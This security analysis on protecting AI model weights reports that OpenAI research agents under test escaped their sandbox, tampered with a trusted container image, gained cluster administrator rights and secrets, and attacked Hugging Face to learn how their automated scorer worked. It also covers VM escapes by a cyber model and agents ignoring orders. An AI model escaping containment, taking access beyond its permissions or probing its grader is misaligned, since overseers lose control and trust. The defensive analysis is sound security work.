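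Some boundaries failed without known damage. From 9 July an agent tried to replace a trusted container image in Artifactory with its own, and it succeeded in changing the stored copy. Any job that then requested the trusted image could have run the agent's code, but OpenAI found no evidence that any did. Similarly, Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the absence of an unauthorised release at Hugging Face does not mean that the agents lacked write access.

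### What OpenAI reports about the weights

OpenAI's technical report and the summary it published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), do not disclose whether the agents could reach any model weights or whether they copied any. The company states that the incident did not affect customer data or the functionality and availability of its products, but none of those categories covers weights. It also does not say which systems the 956 secrets gave access to, whether the compromised cluster could connect to weight storage, or whether investigators checked that storage for unusual reads.

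OpenAI says that by 23 July it had locked down the weights of the research model that led the attack, and of related models, and had shut down the jobs that used them. On 25 July it stopped all training and inference on the research model and on models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down another checkpoint from the family, a low-traffic one that the first shutdown had missed.

OpenAI moved the family's checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original research locations. It also "began rekeying them", which normally means changing the encryption keys so that the old ones no longer work. The report gives no completion date. An earlier update, on 28 July, described the main model as "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" from research access. OpenAI mentions no similar measures for the weights of GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to customers.

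These steps made it harder for anyone to run the model again. They may also have been a precaution against stolen keys, but OpenAI does not give its reasons. New keys, however, protect only the copies a lab still holds. The overlooked checkpoint is a warning for other labs, because a lab that cannot list all its copies will struggle to establish that nobody took one.

Theft of the weights seems unlikely on the published evidence. The agents were trying to pass their test, and Wijk and colleagues found that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. The largest transfer whose size OpenAI gives was a 731-megabyte file that the agents brought into OpenAI's environment from outside. The published weights of Kimi K3 are about 2,100 times larger. But the agents had a route to the internet for more than a week, and by the end they had cluster administrator rights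 and hundreds of secrets. An intruder who wanted the weights would have used that access differently, so the incident is weak evidence of how well OpenAI's weights would have survived a deliberate attempt to steal them.

### Too few controls or a badly built sandbox

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to controls that were not strong or independent enough for models this capable. It concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security goal needs several overlapping controls to prevent, detect and limit an attack, so that an intruder has to defeat all of them. The company says it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws. There were new flaws to find, since JFrog's release notes for the corrected version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI (Willison, 2026).

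Outside critics put more of the blame on the design. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of the security company LangGuard AI, told The Stack that agents did not need to reach a package proxy. He thought they should have asked people or other agents outside the sandbox for packages, which would then appear in a read-only location. He also asked why any traffic could leave the environment, since high-security tests commonly use a data diode, a device that lets data pass in only one direction. The research firm Forrester objected that OpenAI had treated the sandbox boundary as reliable while pushing models to overcome obstacles.

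The dates support the critics. OpenAI knew by 5 July that someone had taken administrator control of Artifactory, and within two days it was running the same kind of test beside a rebuilt copy. The later exploits were new, but they targeted the same weak point. The kernel flaw the agents used on 19 July was also already public. In *When the sandbox won't hold* (Ramesh, 2026), Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, argued that OpenAI relied on a risk assessment made at the start of the test when it should have reassessed as the agents gained new abilities.

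OpenAI's repairs also support much of Keirstead's point. On 20 July, it required these workloads to run in microVMs and at first denied them all outbound network access. It blocked their access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment. A read-only package store would have closed the agents' main message board and main route out. But it would not have fixed the overpowered credentials or the unpatched kernel, so OpenAI is right that one better boundary would not have been enough.

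The two explanations are more compatible than they appear. OpenAI had several controls, but too many of them depended on Artifactory. Artifactory supplied packages, connected sandboxes to the internet, let agents see one another and stored material the agents could use to forge logins. Another control that relied on it would have added little protection. A lab assessing its defences should look for services that several security boundaries depend on, especially services that hold credentials or can reach the internet.

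Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed models hacking real systems during testing. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent more such incidents as agents become more capable. Keirstead's one-way design suits a sandbox that only runs test code, but not the training and inference machines that hold the weights, because data must continually flow out of those machines.

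## Deciding which attackers and routes to plan for

A lab can't stop every possible attacker, so its security team has to choose which ones to plan for. RAND's 2024 study helps with that choice by sorting attacks into five classes, called operational capacity 1 to 5 (OC1 to OC5), according to the people, time, money and access behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up RAND study on protecting research know-how, uses the same definitions.

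| Class | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks |
| OC2 | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure and no access, or an insider with access and far fewer resources | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
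| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state help, such as legal cover | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure built up over decades | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Each class can do everything that the classes below it can. RAND's researchers asked experts to rate, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), how likely one operation of each class was to succeed with each of 38 attack routes. Eight routes got the lowest score for OC1 to OC3 and a higher one for OC4 or OC5. RAND defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class, and placed each protective measure at the level of the weakest class that could feasibly use the route the measure blocks. By that method, when a weaker class becomes able to use a route, the measures against that route should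 move to a lower level.

### When a weaker attacker can buy a missing step

OpenAI's average cost of $1,280 for a Linux root exploit is slightly more than an OC1 attacker's budget, but only about an eighth of an OC2 attacker's. The full search cost $1.2 million, a little above the OC3 limit, and produced hundreds of zero-days. RAND treats access to zero-days at scale as a separate attack route, and its experts disagreed widely about how feasible it was. Comparing budgets is not enough, because the stronger classes also have more people, more time and better attack infrastructure.

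*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the US think tank CSIS, describes AI as adding missing rungs to a ladder. What an attacker still lacks matters as much as what AI supplies, so easier privilege escalation helps most when the attacker can already carry out the other steps of the attack.

Criminals usually lack several of them, but AI helps with those as well. Lawfare describes a hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, even though he was careless enough to edit his CV on the compromised server he was attacking from. A frontier lab should be a harder target, and the motive for attacking one is less obvious. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that thieves wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model, because they lack the hardware and scale to compete on price. They could still demand a ransom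 or sell the weights to someone with more hardware.

States could already do most of what the models now make easier. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told a US House subcommittee that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea had used AI agents at every stage from reconnaissance to removing data. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic. If exploits took less effort to develop, a state could attack more targets and save its best zero-days for the hardest ones.

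Anthropic's security plans leave out the most capable states, so criminals who gain abilities from AI affect what the company commits to do. Banerjee is not concerned about weak attackers strengthened by AI because states would be worse, which is right about the worst case but not about the attackers Anthropic plans for. RAND also scored single operations, and the chance that at least one succeeds rises with the number of attempts.

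Insiders may gain the most from AI that makes privilege escalation easier. A researcher who can log in to a cluster but can't write a kernel exploit could now use AI to write one. RAND puts insiders in OC3 because stopping them takes about as much investment as stopping a criminal syndicate, even though a lone employee has far less money and expertise. RAND's experts were already beginning to agree that labs should put significant effort into insider risk.

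Attackers can also gain initial access through a compromised supplier. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated software supply-chain attacks as feasible even for OC1, because AI developers rely heavily on open-source code. They considered tampering with hardware much harder. These ratings concern the theft of know-how, but a malicious package can also reach machines that hold weights. According to BriefGlance's *Vulnerability Exploitation Overtakes Stolen Credentials as Top Breach Entry Point*, which summarises Verizon's annual breach report, 48 percent of breaches involved an outside vendor. A malicious package may start in a container with few permissions, where it used to need an expensive privilege-escalation exploit to do much harm.

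### The lab's own agents

A lab's own AI agents don't fit well into any of the five attacker classes on RAND's scale. They have an insider's access without needing to be hired, they can make thousands of attempts, and the lab pays for the computing. They also start inside the cluster, often with permission to write and run code. No outsider was directing OpenAI's agents in the July 2026 intrusion.

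Outsiders might also gain access through an agent. RAND's list of routes includes prompts that make a system execute code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that an attacker might poison training data so that a model collects or leaks secrets when triggered. Even without an attacker, a coding assistant with broad access might show an employee material they have no permission to see.

Instructions are a weak way to confine an agent. Ezra and Zhang (2026), in *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck*, describe a criminal campaign in which the attacker's own agents ignored orders to avoid 28 listed countries. Meserole suggests that in higher-risk uses, no single agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A lab should also assume that any agent can gain root on the machine that runs its code, and choose which credentials and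 data to keep there accordingly.

### Testing the old assumptions

Defenders can no longer assume that the kernel is a dependable boundary. Shehada and Qian counted 10,301 catalogued kernel flaws with patches between January 2024 and September 2026: 2,831 from 2024, 2,439 from 2025 and 5,031 from the first nine months of 2026. The kernel has not necessarily become worse, since more searching finds more flaws. Many of the flaws don't give root, but an intruder needs only one that does. OECD's *AI Tools Uncover Critical Linux Kernel Vulnerability* (2026) describes a flaw called Fragnesia, found with AI tools, that let ordinary users become root on all major Linux distributions. The kernel can still delay intruders or force them to do something detectable, but the safety of the weights should not depend on it.

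Privilege escalation is now readily available to anyone with a strong enough model. The price of finding flaws is also falling quickly, so a threat model that relies on a fixed price soon goes out of date. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports tests of publicly available models on a serious flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The models could not find the flaw in May, but one found it for $43 in July and another run found it for $4 in September. Xint has a commercial interest in this result because it sells AI security testing, and exploiting a flaw costs more than finding it. Most attempts in *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* failed even at an intermediate step, but a month later OpenAI's search produced many full exploits.

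Defenders also can't count on getting a patch before attackers have an exploit. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* estimates the mean time to exploit at minus seven days, so exploitation began on average a week before the patch came out. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could pull that average down, but organisations are also slow to install patches. OffSeq's *Verizon DBIR 2026* reports that they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully and had patched only 26 percent of the flaws known to be under attack.

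The last assumption, that human attention limits attackers, is becoming less safe. In the campaign that Ezra and Zhang describe, one operator set a few hundred agents to work on 31 August 2026, using a cheap open-weight model. The agents built a test lab, wrote exploits for two flaws disclosed four days earlier and broke into their first victim in under four hours. The next morning they compromised 11 organisations in 26 seconds, and eventually 395 in total. Ordinary criminals are getting faster too. SecurityWeek reports that the median time for one group to gain access and hand it to another fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant's researchers attribute the drop partly to automation.

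Other attackers work slowly. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* found that intruders were staying undetected for longer, as sophisticated espionage groups and insiders favoured stealthy, long-term access. A lab therefore needs to be able to stop a fast attack within minutes and to detect one that unfolds over months.

### What a cheaper step does to the whole attack

An invented example shows how much a cheap exploit can save different attackers. Suppose a thief has to pay $50,000 for a foothold, $100,000 to escape from a container to root, $100,000 to cross another boundary inside the cluster, and $50,000 to get a copy of the weights out, for a total of $300,000.

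If the cost of escaping the container falls to $1,280, the total drops to $201,280. If the other internal boundary is also a shared Linux kernel, and a second exploit costs the same, the total drops to $102,560. The thief then spends 97.5 percent of the money on getting in and getting the file out. Doubling the cost of both kernel exploits would add only $2,560, while doubling the cost of getting the file out would add $50,000.

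Suppose the lab has a 30 percent chance of noticing each step. If detection at each step is independent, an attempt has a 24 percent chance (0.7⁴) of passing all four steps unnoticed. An insider skips the first step, and a saboteur who only wants to damage the weights skips the last.

| Attacker | Steps | Original cost | Cost with two cheap exploits | Chance of going unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
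| Outside thief | 4 | $300,000 | $102,560 | 24% |
| Inside thief | 3 | $250,000 | $52,560 | 34% |
| Outside saboteur | 3 | $250,000 | $52,560 | 34% |
| Inside saboteur | 2 | $200,000 | $2,560 | 49% |

The outside thief's cost falls by about two-thirds but is still ten times the OC2 budget, while the inside saboteur's falls by almost 99 percent, to an amount many employees could pay themselves. An AI agent that the lab runs inside its cluster starts from the same position as the insider.

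Lower costs also allow more attempts. Three attempts by the outside thief would now cost $307,680, about what one cost before. If each has an independent 24 percent chance of going unseen, the chance that at least one does is 56 percent. This assumes that the lab changes nothing after catching an attempt. A quick response could make the chance much lower.

However, the chances of detection at each step may not be independent. If one monitoring tool covers all four steps and can't detect a particular method, it may miss the whole attack. In the extreme case, where the tool detects either every step of an attack or none, 70 percent of attempts go undetected instead of 24 percent. An intruder with root can also hide the later steps by tampering with local logs.

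Attackers also differ in skill. Suppose that half are clumsy, with a 50 percent chance of being noticed at each step, and half are careful, with a 10 percent chance. The average is still 30 percent, but 36 percent of attempts now go unnoticed, and careful attackers make about nine in ten of those. A lab that measures its detection rate against clumsy attempts will overestimate how well it can catch careful attackers.

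### What cheap exploits do not change

Stolen credentials can make kernel exploits unnecessary. In the invented example, a thief who acquires a credential for the weight storage pays only for the foothold and the exit, which together cost $100,000. The route through both kernels costs only $2,560 more. Passwork, which sells password management software, notes that in Verizon's data stolen credentials were the first step in 13 percent of breaches and played some part in 39 percent. An employee with permission to read the weights can copy them without root, and one with permission to write can damage them.

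Distillation avoids the cluster altogether. The attacker sends many questions through ordinary customer accounts and trains another model on the answers. RAND includes this among its 38 routes even though the original weights never leave the lab. Meserole warns that distillation transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards, and that any criminal can use the copy if someone releases it openly. The attacker gets only an imitation of the model and has to pay to train it. Kernel hardening and encrypted storage don't help, because the answers leave through the service the lab sells. The lab has to look for suspicious patterns in customer accounts instead.

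Unlike saboteurs, who don't have to send anything out of the cluster, thieves who want the weights themselves still have to get a very large file out, although root access may give them credentials for a service that can send it.

### Is the kernel the real bottleneck?

There is a good case that lacking a kernel exploit rarely stopped attackers. *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026), a Microsoft study of real attacks, found that attackers concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of catalogued flaws, so thousands of kernel flaws need not lead to as many attacks. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even the weakest attackers could use exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and social engineering, which work mainly because of human error. OpenAI's timeline suggests that its agents began reading secrets before they used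 the kernel exploit in July.

Ezra and Zhang take the opposite view. They argue that the skilled work of turning a flaw into an exploit was the main constraint on attackers, and that it now takes little effort. They write for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and their follow-up, *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* (2026), sets out business opportunities they see in the change. Their examples are also of attacks on software exposed to the internet, so they are better evidence that footholds have become easier to gain than that privilege escalation has become easier.

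Breach statistics don't settle the matter either. Verizon (2026) found that 31 percent of breaches began with an exploited vulnerability, putting this route ahead of stolen credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers attributed this more to slow patching than to AI. But the figure covers only how attackers got in, not how often they then needed root. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) also gives the reporting period as November 2024 to October 2025, when kernel exploits still took scarce specialists to write. Attackers avoid difficult methods when easier ones work, so past data can't show how often they will use kernel exploits now that AI has made them easier to write.

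When AI makes privilege escalation easy, defenders should assume that an intruder who gets a foothold on a machine will get root, and work out what they could reach next. If untrusted code shares a kernel with the weights, or with a credential that gives access to them, even a small foothold is an emergency. A foothold is less serious on a machine that holds only narrow, short-lived credentials, because an intruder with root still has to find another way to reach the weights.

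### An order for ranking routes

Tsarfaty and Begam recommend ranking flaws by the likelihood of exploitation, the exposure of the system and the damage that a successful attack could do. For routes to the weights, it makes sense to start with what an intruder could reach, because estimates of likelihood go out of date as exploits get cheaper. Theft and sabotage need separate entries even when they start in the same place, since sabotage doesn't require an exit. Distillation belongs on a list of its own, for the team that monitors customer accounts. A lab could then rank the remaining routes in this order:

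1. Routes that need no exploit, such as standing permission to read or change weights, powerful credentials on ordinary machines, and forgotten copies. Insiders can use these immediately, and so can anyone who steals the right login.
2. Routes where only a shared kernel separates untrusted code from the weights or from credentials that open them. Untrusted code includes outside packages and anything an AI agent writes or runs. The lab should treat the cost of crossing the kernel as close to zero.
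3. Routes through shared services that accept requests from untrusted jobs and also hold secrets or connect to the internet. OpenAI's package service was one of these. A service that can reach the weights directly belongs in the first or second group.
4. Routes that require an escape from a virtual machine. The public evidence of AI doing this is thinner, but these routes should move up if the price falls.
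5. Routes that require physical access or compromised hardware. These mostly suit states, but a lab that intends to resist OC4 attackers should start work on them early, because secure buildings and independent checks on hardware suppliers take a long time to arrange.

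## Separating tenants on shared GPU clusters

An intruder with root on one machine can access every other job running there, so a lab has to decide which jobs may share a machine. Sharing is normal on a GPU cluster because the hardware is expensive and many jobs need only part of a server or run for only a few hours. A tenant is any customer, team, workload or AI agent that shares hardware with others it should not be able to reach.

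### What tenants have in common

A researcher submits a job to a scheduler, usually Slurm or Kubernetes, which picks a node with enough free GPUs. A node is one server, typically with eight GPUs. The node starts the job in a container, and software such as NVIDIA's Container Toolkit connects the container to the GPUs. The program then sends its work to the GPUs through the GPU driver, part of which runs inside the host's kernel.

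Operators can also divide a single GPU. Time-slicing lets several jobs take turns on one card, but without the memory and fault isolation of separate cards. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits a card into up to seven parts, each with its own memory and processing units, but one driver still manages them all.

Large jobs spread across many nodes, joined by NVLink inside a server or rack and by InfiniBand or fast Ethernet beyond it. These networks let one machine write into another's memory with little involvement from either kernel. fabric-lib used this to move a trillion-parameter model in 1.3 seconds. Such transfers bypass the kernel's network filters, so keeping tenants apart depends on settings in the switches and network cards. Most nodes also mount the same storage. Some network file systems rely on each node to report which user is requesting a file, so root on one node can be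 enough to impersonate other users.

Two jobs on the same node share its kernel, GPU driver and container software. If the scheduler puts them on different nodes, they still share the scheduler, the network and the storage.

### Five kinds of separation

An ordinary container relies on the host's kernel and runs with almost no loss of speed. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* tells customers of its Kubernetes service not to treat containers as a security boundary, because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". Anthropic tells users of its sandboxing software that sandboxed processes share the host's kernel, and suggests gVisor or a separate virtual machine for stronger isolation.

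Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine* puts the code that a container's user has to trust at about 40 million lines, compared with about 250,000 for a virtual machine. Unikraft sells microVM technology, and its comparison overstates the difference, though the difference is still large. Much of the host kernel's code is for hardware that a given server doesn't have, and a hypervisor built into Linux also depends on other parts of that kernel.

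gVisor, which Google developed, is a kernel that runs as an ordinary program. It intercepts a job's requests and handles most of them itself, so far fewer reach the host's kernel. SoftwareSeni's *AI Agent Sandboxing Explained* puts the slowdown at 10 to 30 percent for work that reads and writes a lot of data, and very little for computation. Loading a checkpoint would suffer more than the arithmetic of training. Some programs also fail under gVisor because it doesn't reproduce Linux exactly. gVisor's website describes one way to find them, which is to run the same tests with and without gVisor and have an AI agent diagnose the differences. An advantage for labs that rent their servers is that gVisor can run inside an ordinary virtual machine.

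MicroVMs give each job its own kernel. Firecracker, which Amazon developed for its cloud, starts one in under 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 mebibytes of memory for each, excluding the memory the guest uses, according to its developers. It emulates only five devices, which leaves a malicious guest little to attack. Kata Containers runs Kubernetes jobs in microVMs, and its overhead depends on whether it uses Firecracker or another hypervisor. The overhead of microVMs is evidently manageable at scale. *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1* (Abdulhussein, 2026) describes how the coding company Replit moved to them for hundreds of millions of projects.

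A full virtual machine emulates more of a computer, and with GPU passthrough it directly controls a whole physical card. In *GPU Passthrough Performance*, Walters, Younge and colleagues (2014) measured 98 to 100 percent of normal speed with KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux. The cards they tested are now very old, but most traffic between program and card still bypasses the hypervisor. Passthrough reduces utilisation more than speed, because a tenant who needs a third of a card occupies all of it.

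A dedicated machine has no virtualisation to slow it down, but a job that needs only one GPU on an eight-GPU server leaves the other seven idle.

| Separation | Boundary relied on | Main cost | Still shared within the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Host kernel | Almost none | Kernel, GPU driver, container software |
| gVisor | gVisor's kernel, then the host's | 10–30% on data-heavy work | Host kernel (far fewer requests reach it), GPU driver, container software |
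| MicroVM | Hypervisor | Under 125 ms to start, under 5 MiB each | Hypervisor, host kernel, processor |
| Virtual machine with GPU passthrough | Hypervisor, and hardware that limits which memory a card can reach | 0–2% of speed with KVM; part-used cards | Hypervisor, host kernel, and each card with its next tenant |
| Dedicated machine | Network, scheduler and storage permissions | Idle GPUs | Nothing at the same time, but firmware passes to the next tenant |

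### Copy Fail

In April 2026, a Linux kernel flaw called Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431), which lets an ordinary user become root, tested several of these boundaries. According to the bug bounty company Bugcrowd, the security firm Theori found it with its AI system, Xint Code, in about an hour of scanning after one prompt. The scan covered only the kernel's cryptography code, so someone had already narrowed the search.

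The Copy Fail flaw had been in Linux since 2017. In *High Vulnerability in the Linux Kernel ("Copy Fail")* (2026), CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, warned that it affected every mainstream distribution whose kernel was built since then and lacked the fix. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, Linux's security team received the report on 23 March, developers committed a fix on 1 April, and public disclosure came on 29 April. A working exploit was public within a day. On 30 April, CERT-EU still knew of no distribution that had shipped a fixed kernel package. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added Copy Fail to its list of exploited flaws on 1 May and gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it, according to VPNCentral's *CISA warns Linux Copy Fail flaw is being exploited*.

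Containers gave poor protection because the flaw changes the kernel's in-memory copies of files, which all containers on a host share. E2B, a company that rents sandboxes for AI agents, pointed out that a change in one container reaches every other tenant on the host, while the file on disk looks untouched. CERT-EU advised protecting Kubernetes nodes and the machines that automatically build and test software first.

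GPU clouds were affected too. Nebius' *[Security Advisory] CVE-2026-31431* warned customers about Nebius' computing instances, managed Kubernetes service and Soperator clusters, which run Slurm. Hyperstack's *Security advisory* (2026) asked customers to apply a temporary fix to all their Linux virtual machines. AWS's *Ongoing updates on Copy.fail and variants* (2026) promised that by 15 May customers could patch their HyperPod clusters, which AWS offers for training large models. That was 16 days after the exploit became public, and customers had to install the update themselves.

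gVisor held. Google Cloud lists both of its main types of Kubernetes cluster, Standard and Autopilot, as affected, but not containers that use GKE Sandbox, its version of gVisor. Copy Fail was also no exception. Between 30 April and 14 May, Google Cloud published five bulletins on kernel flaws that give root, including Fragnesia and a related pair called DirtyFrag, and GKE Sandbox was unaffected in all five. Autopilot's stricter default settings protected it from several of the others, but not from Copy Fail.

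Copy Fail could let an intruder become root inside a microVM, because each microVM runs its own Linux kernel and that kernel had the flaw. Copy Fail alone would not have let them reach another customer's microVM. Bugcrowd and AWS probably had different boundaries in mind when they assessed Fargate, an AWS container service. Bugcrowd lists Firecracker microVMs as unaffected, along with Fargate, which it says runs on Firecracker. AWS lists Fargate as affected, with patches due by 15 and 19 May.

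"Unaffected" in such a list therefore means only that an attacker can't use the flaw to cross from one tenant to another. If a lab runs several mutually untrusted jobs in one microVM, the flaw exposes them to each other just as it would expose containers on an ordinary server.

### Hypervisors have flaws too

Copy Fail did not threaten the hypervisor, so it is not evidence of how well virtual machines withstand an attack on the hypervisor. The vulnerability that Carlini and colleagues reported in a virtual machine monitor was an early sign of trouble, though Mythos Preview could not use it to escape. Four months later, another model escaped from a virtual machine.

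Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, describes a test for the security company Trail of Bits. He asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised in security, to break out of the sort of virtual machine he would normally use as a sandbox. It ran on KVM and QEMU, the standard Linux combination, and he counts three escapes:

- The first relied on a flaw published a few weeks earlier. It crashed the host after about an hour, and Dinaburg is confident that the model would have made it work with more revision.
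- After he updated the host, the model got out by combining two flaws that developers had already fixed but that his version of Debian still contained.
- He then rebuilt QEMU from the latest source code with only the features he needed. The model worked for about 12 hours and escaped with three zero-days and one flaw that already had a fix.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The model started outside the virtual machine, so it could examine the host directly. Dinaburg had turned off the host's protections against processor flaws, and he rebooted the machine whenever it locked up. But the third result is hard to dismiss, because he had installed updates, which is how a lab usually responds to a known flaw. A lab should no longer treat escape from a general-purpose virtual machine as unlikely when the tenant is a capable agent. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an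 AI Agent*, quotes the conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine has too much to attack, and that even adding a display gives an attacker more to target.

MicroVMs leave most of those features out. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment, though vulnerabilities remained. Some Firecracker vulnerabilities are already public. AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) describes a flaw in Firecracker's jailer, a companion program meant to confine anyone who gets out of the microVM. The flaw could let an attacker overwrite files on the host. Zus Health's *Severe/Critical Security Bulletins in the Last 7 Days* includes an AWS notice from April about CVE-2026-5747, a memory-corruption flaw in Firecracker's code for virtual devices. A newer version of Firecracker fixes both flaws.

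*Firecracker VM Escape* (Yibelo, November 2026) reports gaining root on a host from inside a Firecracker microVM. The attack went through the host's Linux kernel, which every microVM on KVM depends on, so Firecracker's small size did not prevent it. Yibelo's company sells security testing and so benefits from results like this one.

Such flaws are still much rarer than the ones that defeat containers. Sultan (2026), in *Linux kernel CVEs published since 2026-07-01*, sorted 481 kernel flaws by severity and exposure and found none that needed an emergency patch everywhere, though a few were urgent for particular setups. One of these, CVE-2026-53360, lets a guest become root on a host that runs untrusted guests under AMD's SEV-SNP, a confidential-computing feature that a lab might well have turned on to improve its security.

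The type of sandbox matters more than the product, at least for design. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) compares five products on measures such as exposure to the host and history of flaws. The types (microVM, user-space kernel and container) differ clearly on every architectural measure, while products of the same type do not. A lab can reasonably choose between products of the same type by how quickly each supplier picks up security fixes.

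Before the July intrusion, OpenAI gave each training or evaluation run its own container, but the agents escaped. In the plan of action it published afterwards, OpenAI requires high-risk or untrusted model code to run in "isolated, virtual-machine-based sandboxes". That rule still allows poor choices, such as an ordinary QEMU machine like Dinaburg's. OpenAI also assumes in the plan that attackers may take over an individual node, which is the right assumption whichever hypervisor a lab uses.

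### The GPU layer

A microVM does not solve the GPU driver problem. None of Firecracker's five emulated devices is a GPU, so a job that needs one has to get it some other way, and every other way gives the job access to a driver.

gVisor passes many GPU requests on to the driver in the host's kernel. A flaw in that driver can therefore still expose the whole host, even though gVisor blocks most other routes to the kernel. With passthrough, the driver runs inside the virtual machine, and an intruder who exploits it gets root only there. But they then control a physical card with its own firmware, and the host depends on hardware called an IOMMU to stop the card from reading other tenants' memory. When several virtual machines share one card, a manager on the host divides it between them, and NVIDIA has published flaws in its manager that a malicious guest could trigger.

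The software that attaches GPUs to containers has also had serious flaws. In September 2024, the cloud security company Wiz disclosed one in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit. NVIDIA had to issue a second fix because attackers could get around the first. In July 2025, Wiz disclosed another flaw in the toolkit, which it named NVIDIAScape. Both flaws let an attacker use a malicious container image to take over the host.

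| Flaw | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 (Container Toolkit) | A malicious image could reach the host's files and take over the host | Version 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 (Container Toolkit) | Bypassed the fix for CVE-2024-0132 | Version 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266, NVIDIAScape (Container Toolkit) | A malicious image could run code as root on the host | Version 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23280 (Linux GPU driver) | A local user could corrupt kernel memory and might gain higher privileges | NVIDIA's October 2025 driver updates |
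| CVE-2026-53492 (containerd) | Someone allowed to create jobs could attach the host's files and devices to a container | June 2026 updates |

The last flaw in the table is in containerd, the program that starts containers on many Kubernetes nodes, rather than in NVIDIA's code. It concerns the standard method for attaching devices such as GPUs. Google Cloud notes that containerd performs this step on the host before gVisor starts, so gVisor can't guard it. Google rated the flaw below critical for its own customers because an attacker first needs permission to create jobs. On a research cluster, many people and automated systems are likely to have that permission.

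Data can also stay on a GPU after the job that used it has finished. In January 2024, Sorensen and Khlaaf of Trail of Bits disclosed LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a vulnerability that let one program read data another had left in a GPU's fast on-chip memory. It affected some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, but they did not find it on NVIDIA's. On one AMD card, they recovered about 181 megabytes for every query to a small language model, enough to reconstruct its answers. They targeted chat text, but the same memory also holds pieces of the weights during a calculation.

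GPU makers have since released fixes for LeftoverLocals, but passthrough can also leave one tenant's data behind for the next. The departing tenant controlled the driver, so the operator can't rely on it to have cleared the card's memory. The host should reset the card and clear the memory itself before anyone else uses it. When tenants use parts of one card at the same time, one may also be able to corrupt another's data in memory.

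### Where to put each job

A lab can decide where to place a job based on the most sensitive data the job can read and the least trusted code it runs. Jobs that run untrusted code shouldn't share a host with jobs that can read frontier weights, even in separate virtual machines. If a single job does both, the lab should split it.

Evaluation agents are the easiest tenants to separate. Their sandboxes don't need the weights, which stay on the inference servers, and most don't need a GPU. Those can run in microVMs on servers without GPUs, which puts the GPU driver and the Container Toolkit out of the agents' reach. The same separation works for reinforcement learning, where agents may need their sandboxes for a long time. In *From fork() to Fleet*, a talk on sandboxes, OpenAI engineer Bhardwaj (2026) argues that persistent disks and efficient snapshots make this kind of work reliable. But a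 snapshot also preserves anything an intruder has left in the sandbox, so a lab should rebuild a suspect sandbox from a clean image instead of restoring it from a snapshot.

Suppose an invented lab has 100 servers with eight GPUs each, and 20 more without GPUs. It could divide them like this:

| Work | GPUs needed | Placement | GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference with frontier weights | 400 | Dedicated servers in a separate cluster, with no outside code and no researcher logins | 50 |
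| Ordinary research without frontier weights | 300 | Containers, with each server reserved for one team at a time | 38 |
| Evaluation agents that need a GPU | 20 | One virtual machine per agent, with whole cards passed through | 3 |
| Untrusted outside code that needs a GPU | 12 | One virtual machine per tenant, on servers that hold no lab credentials | 2 |
| All other evaluation agents and untrusted code | 0 | One microVM per job, on the 20 servers without GPUs | 0 |

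The four GPU pools take 93 servers. Packing all 732 GPUs' worth of work together would take 92, so separation requires one extra server. Giving the 12 outside tenants, who each need one GPU, their own servers would leave 84 GPUs idle. Virtual machines on shared hosts are a reasonable compromise for these tenants because one who escapes reaches only other outsiders' work. The hosts must hold nothing that gives access to the rest of the cluster.

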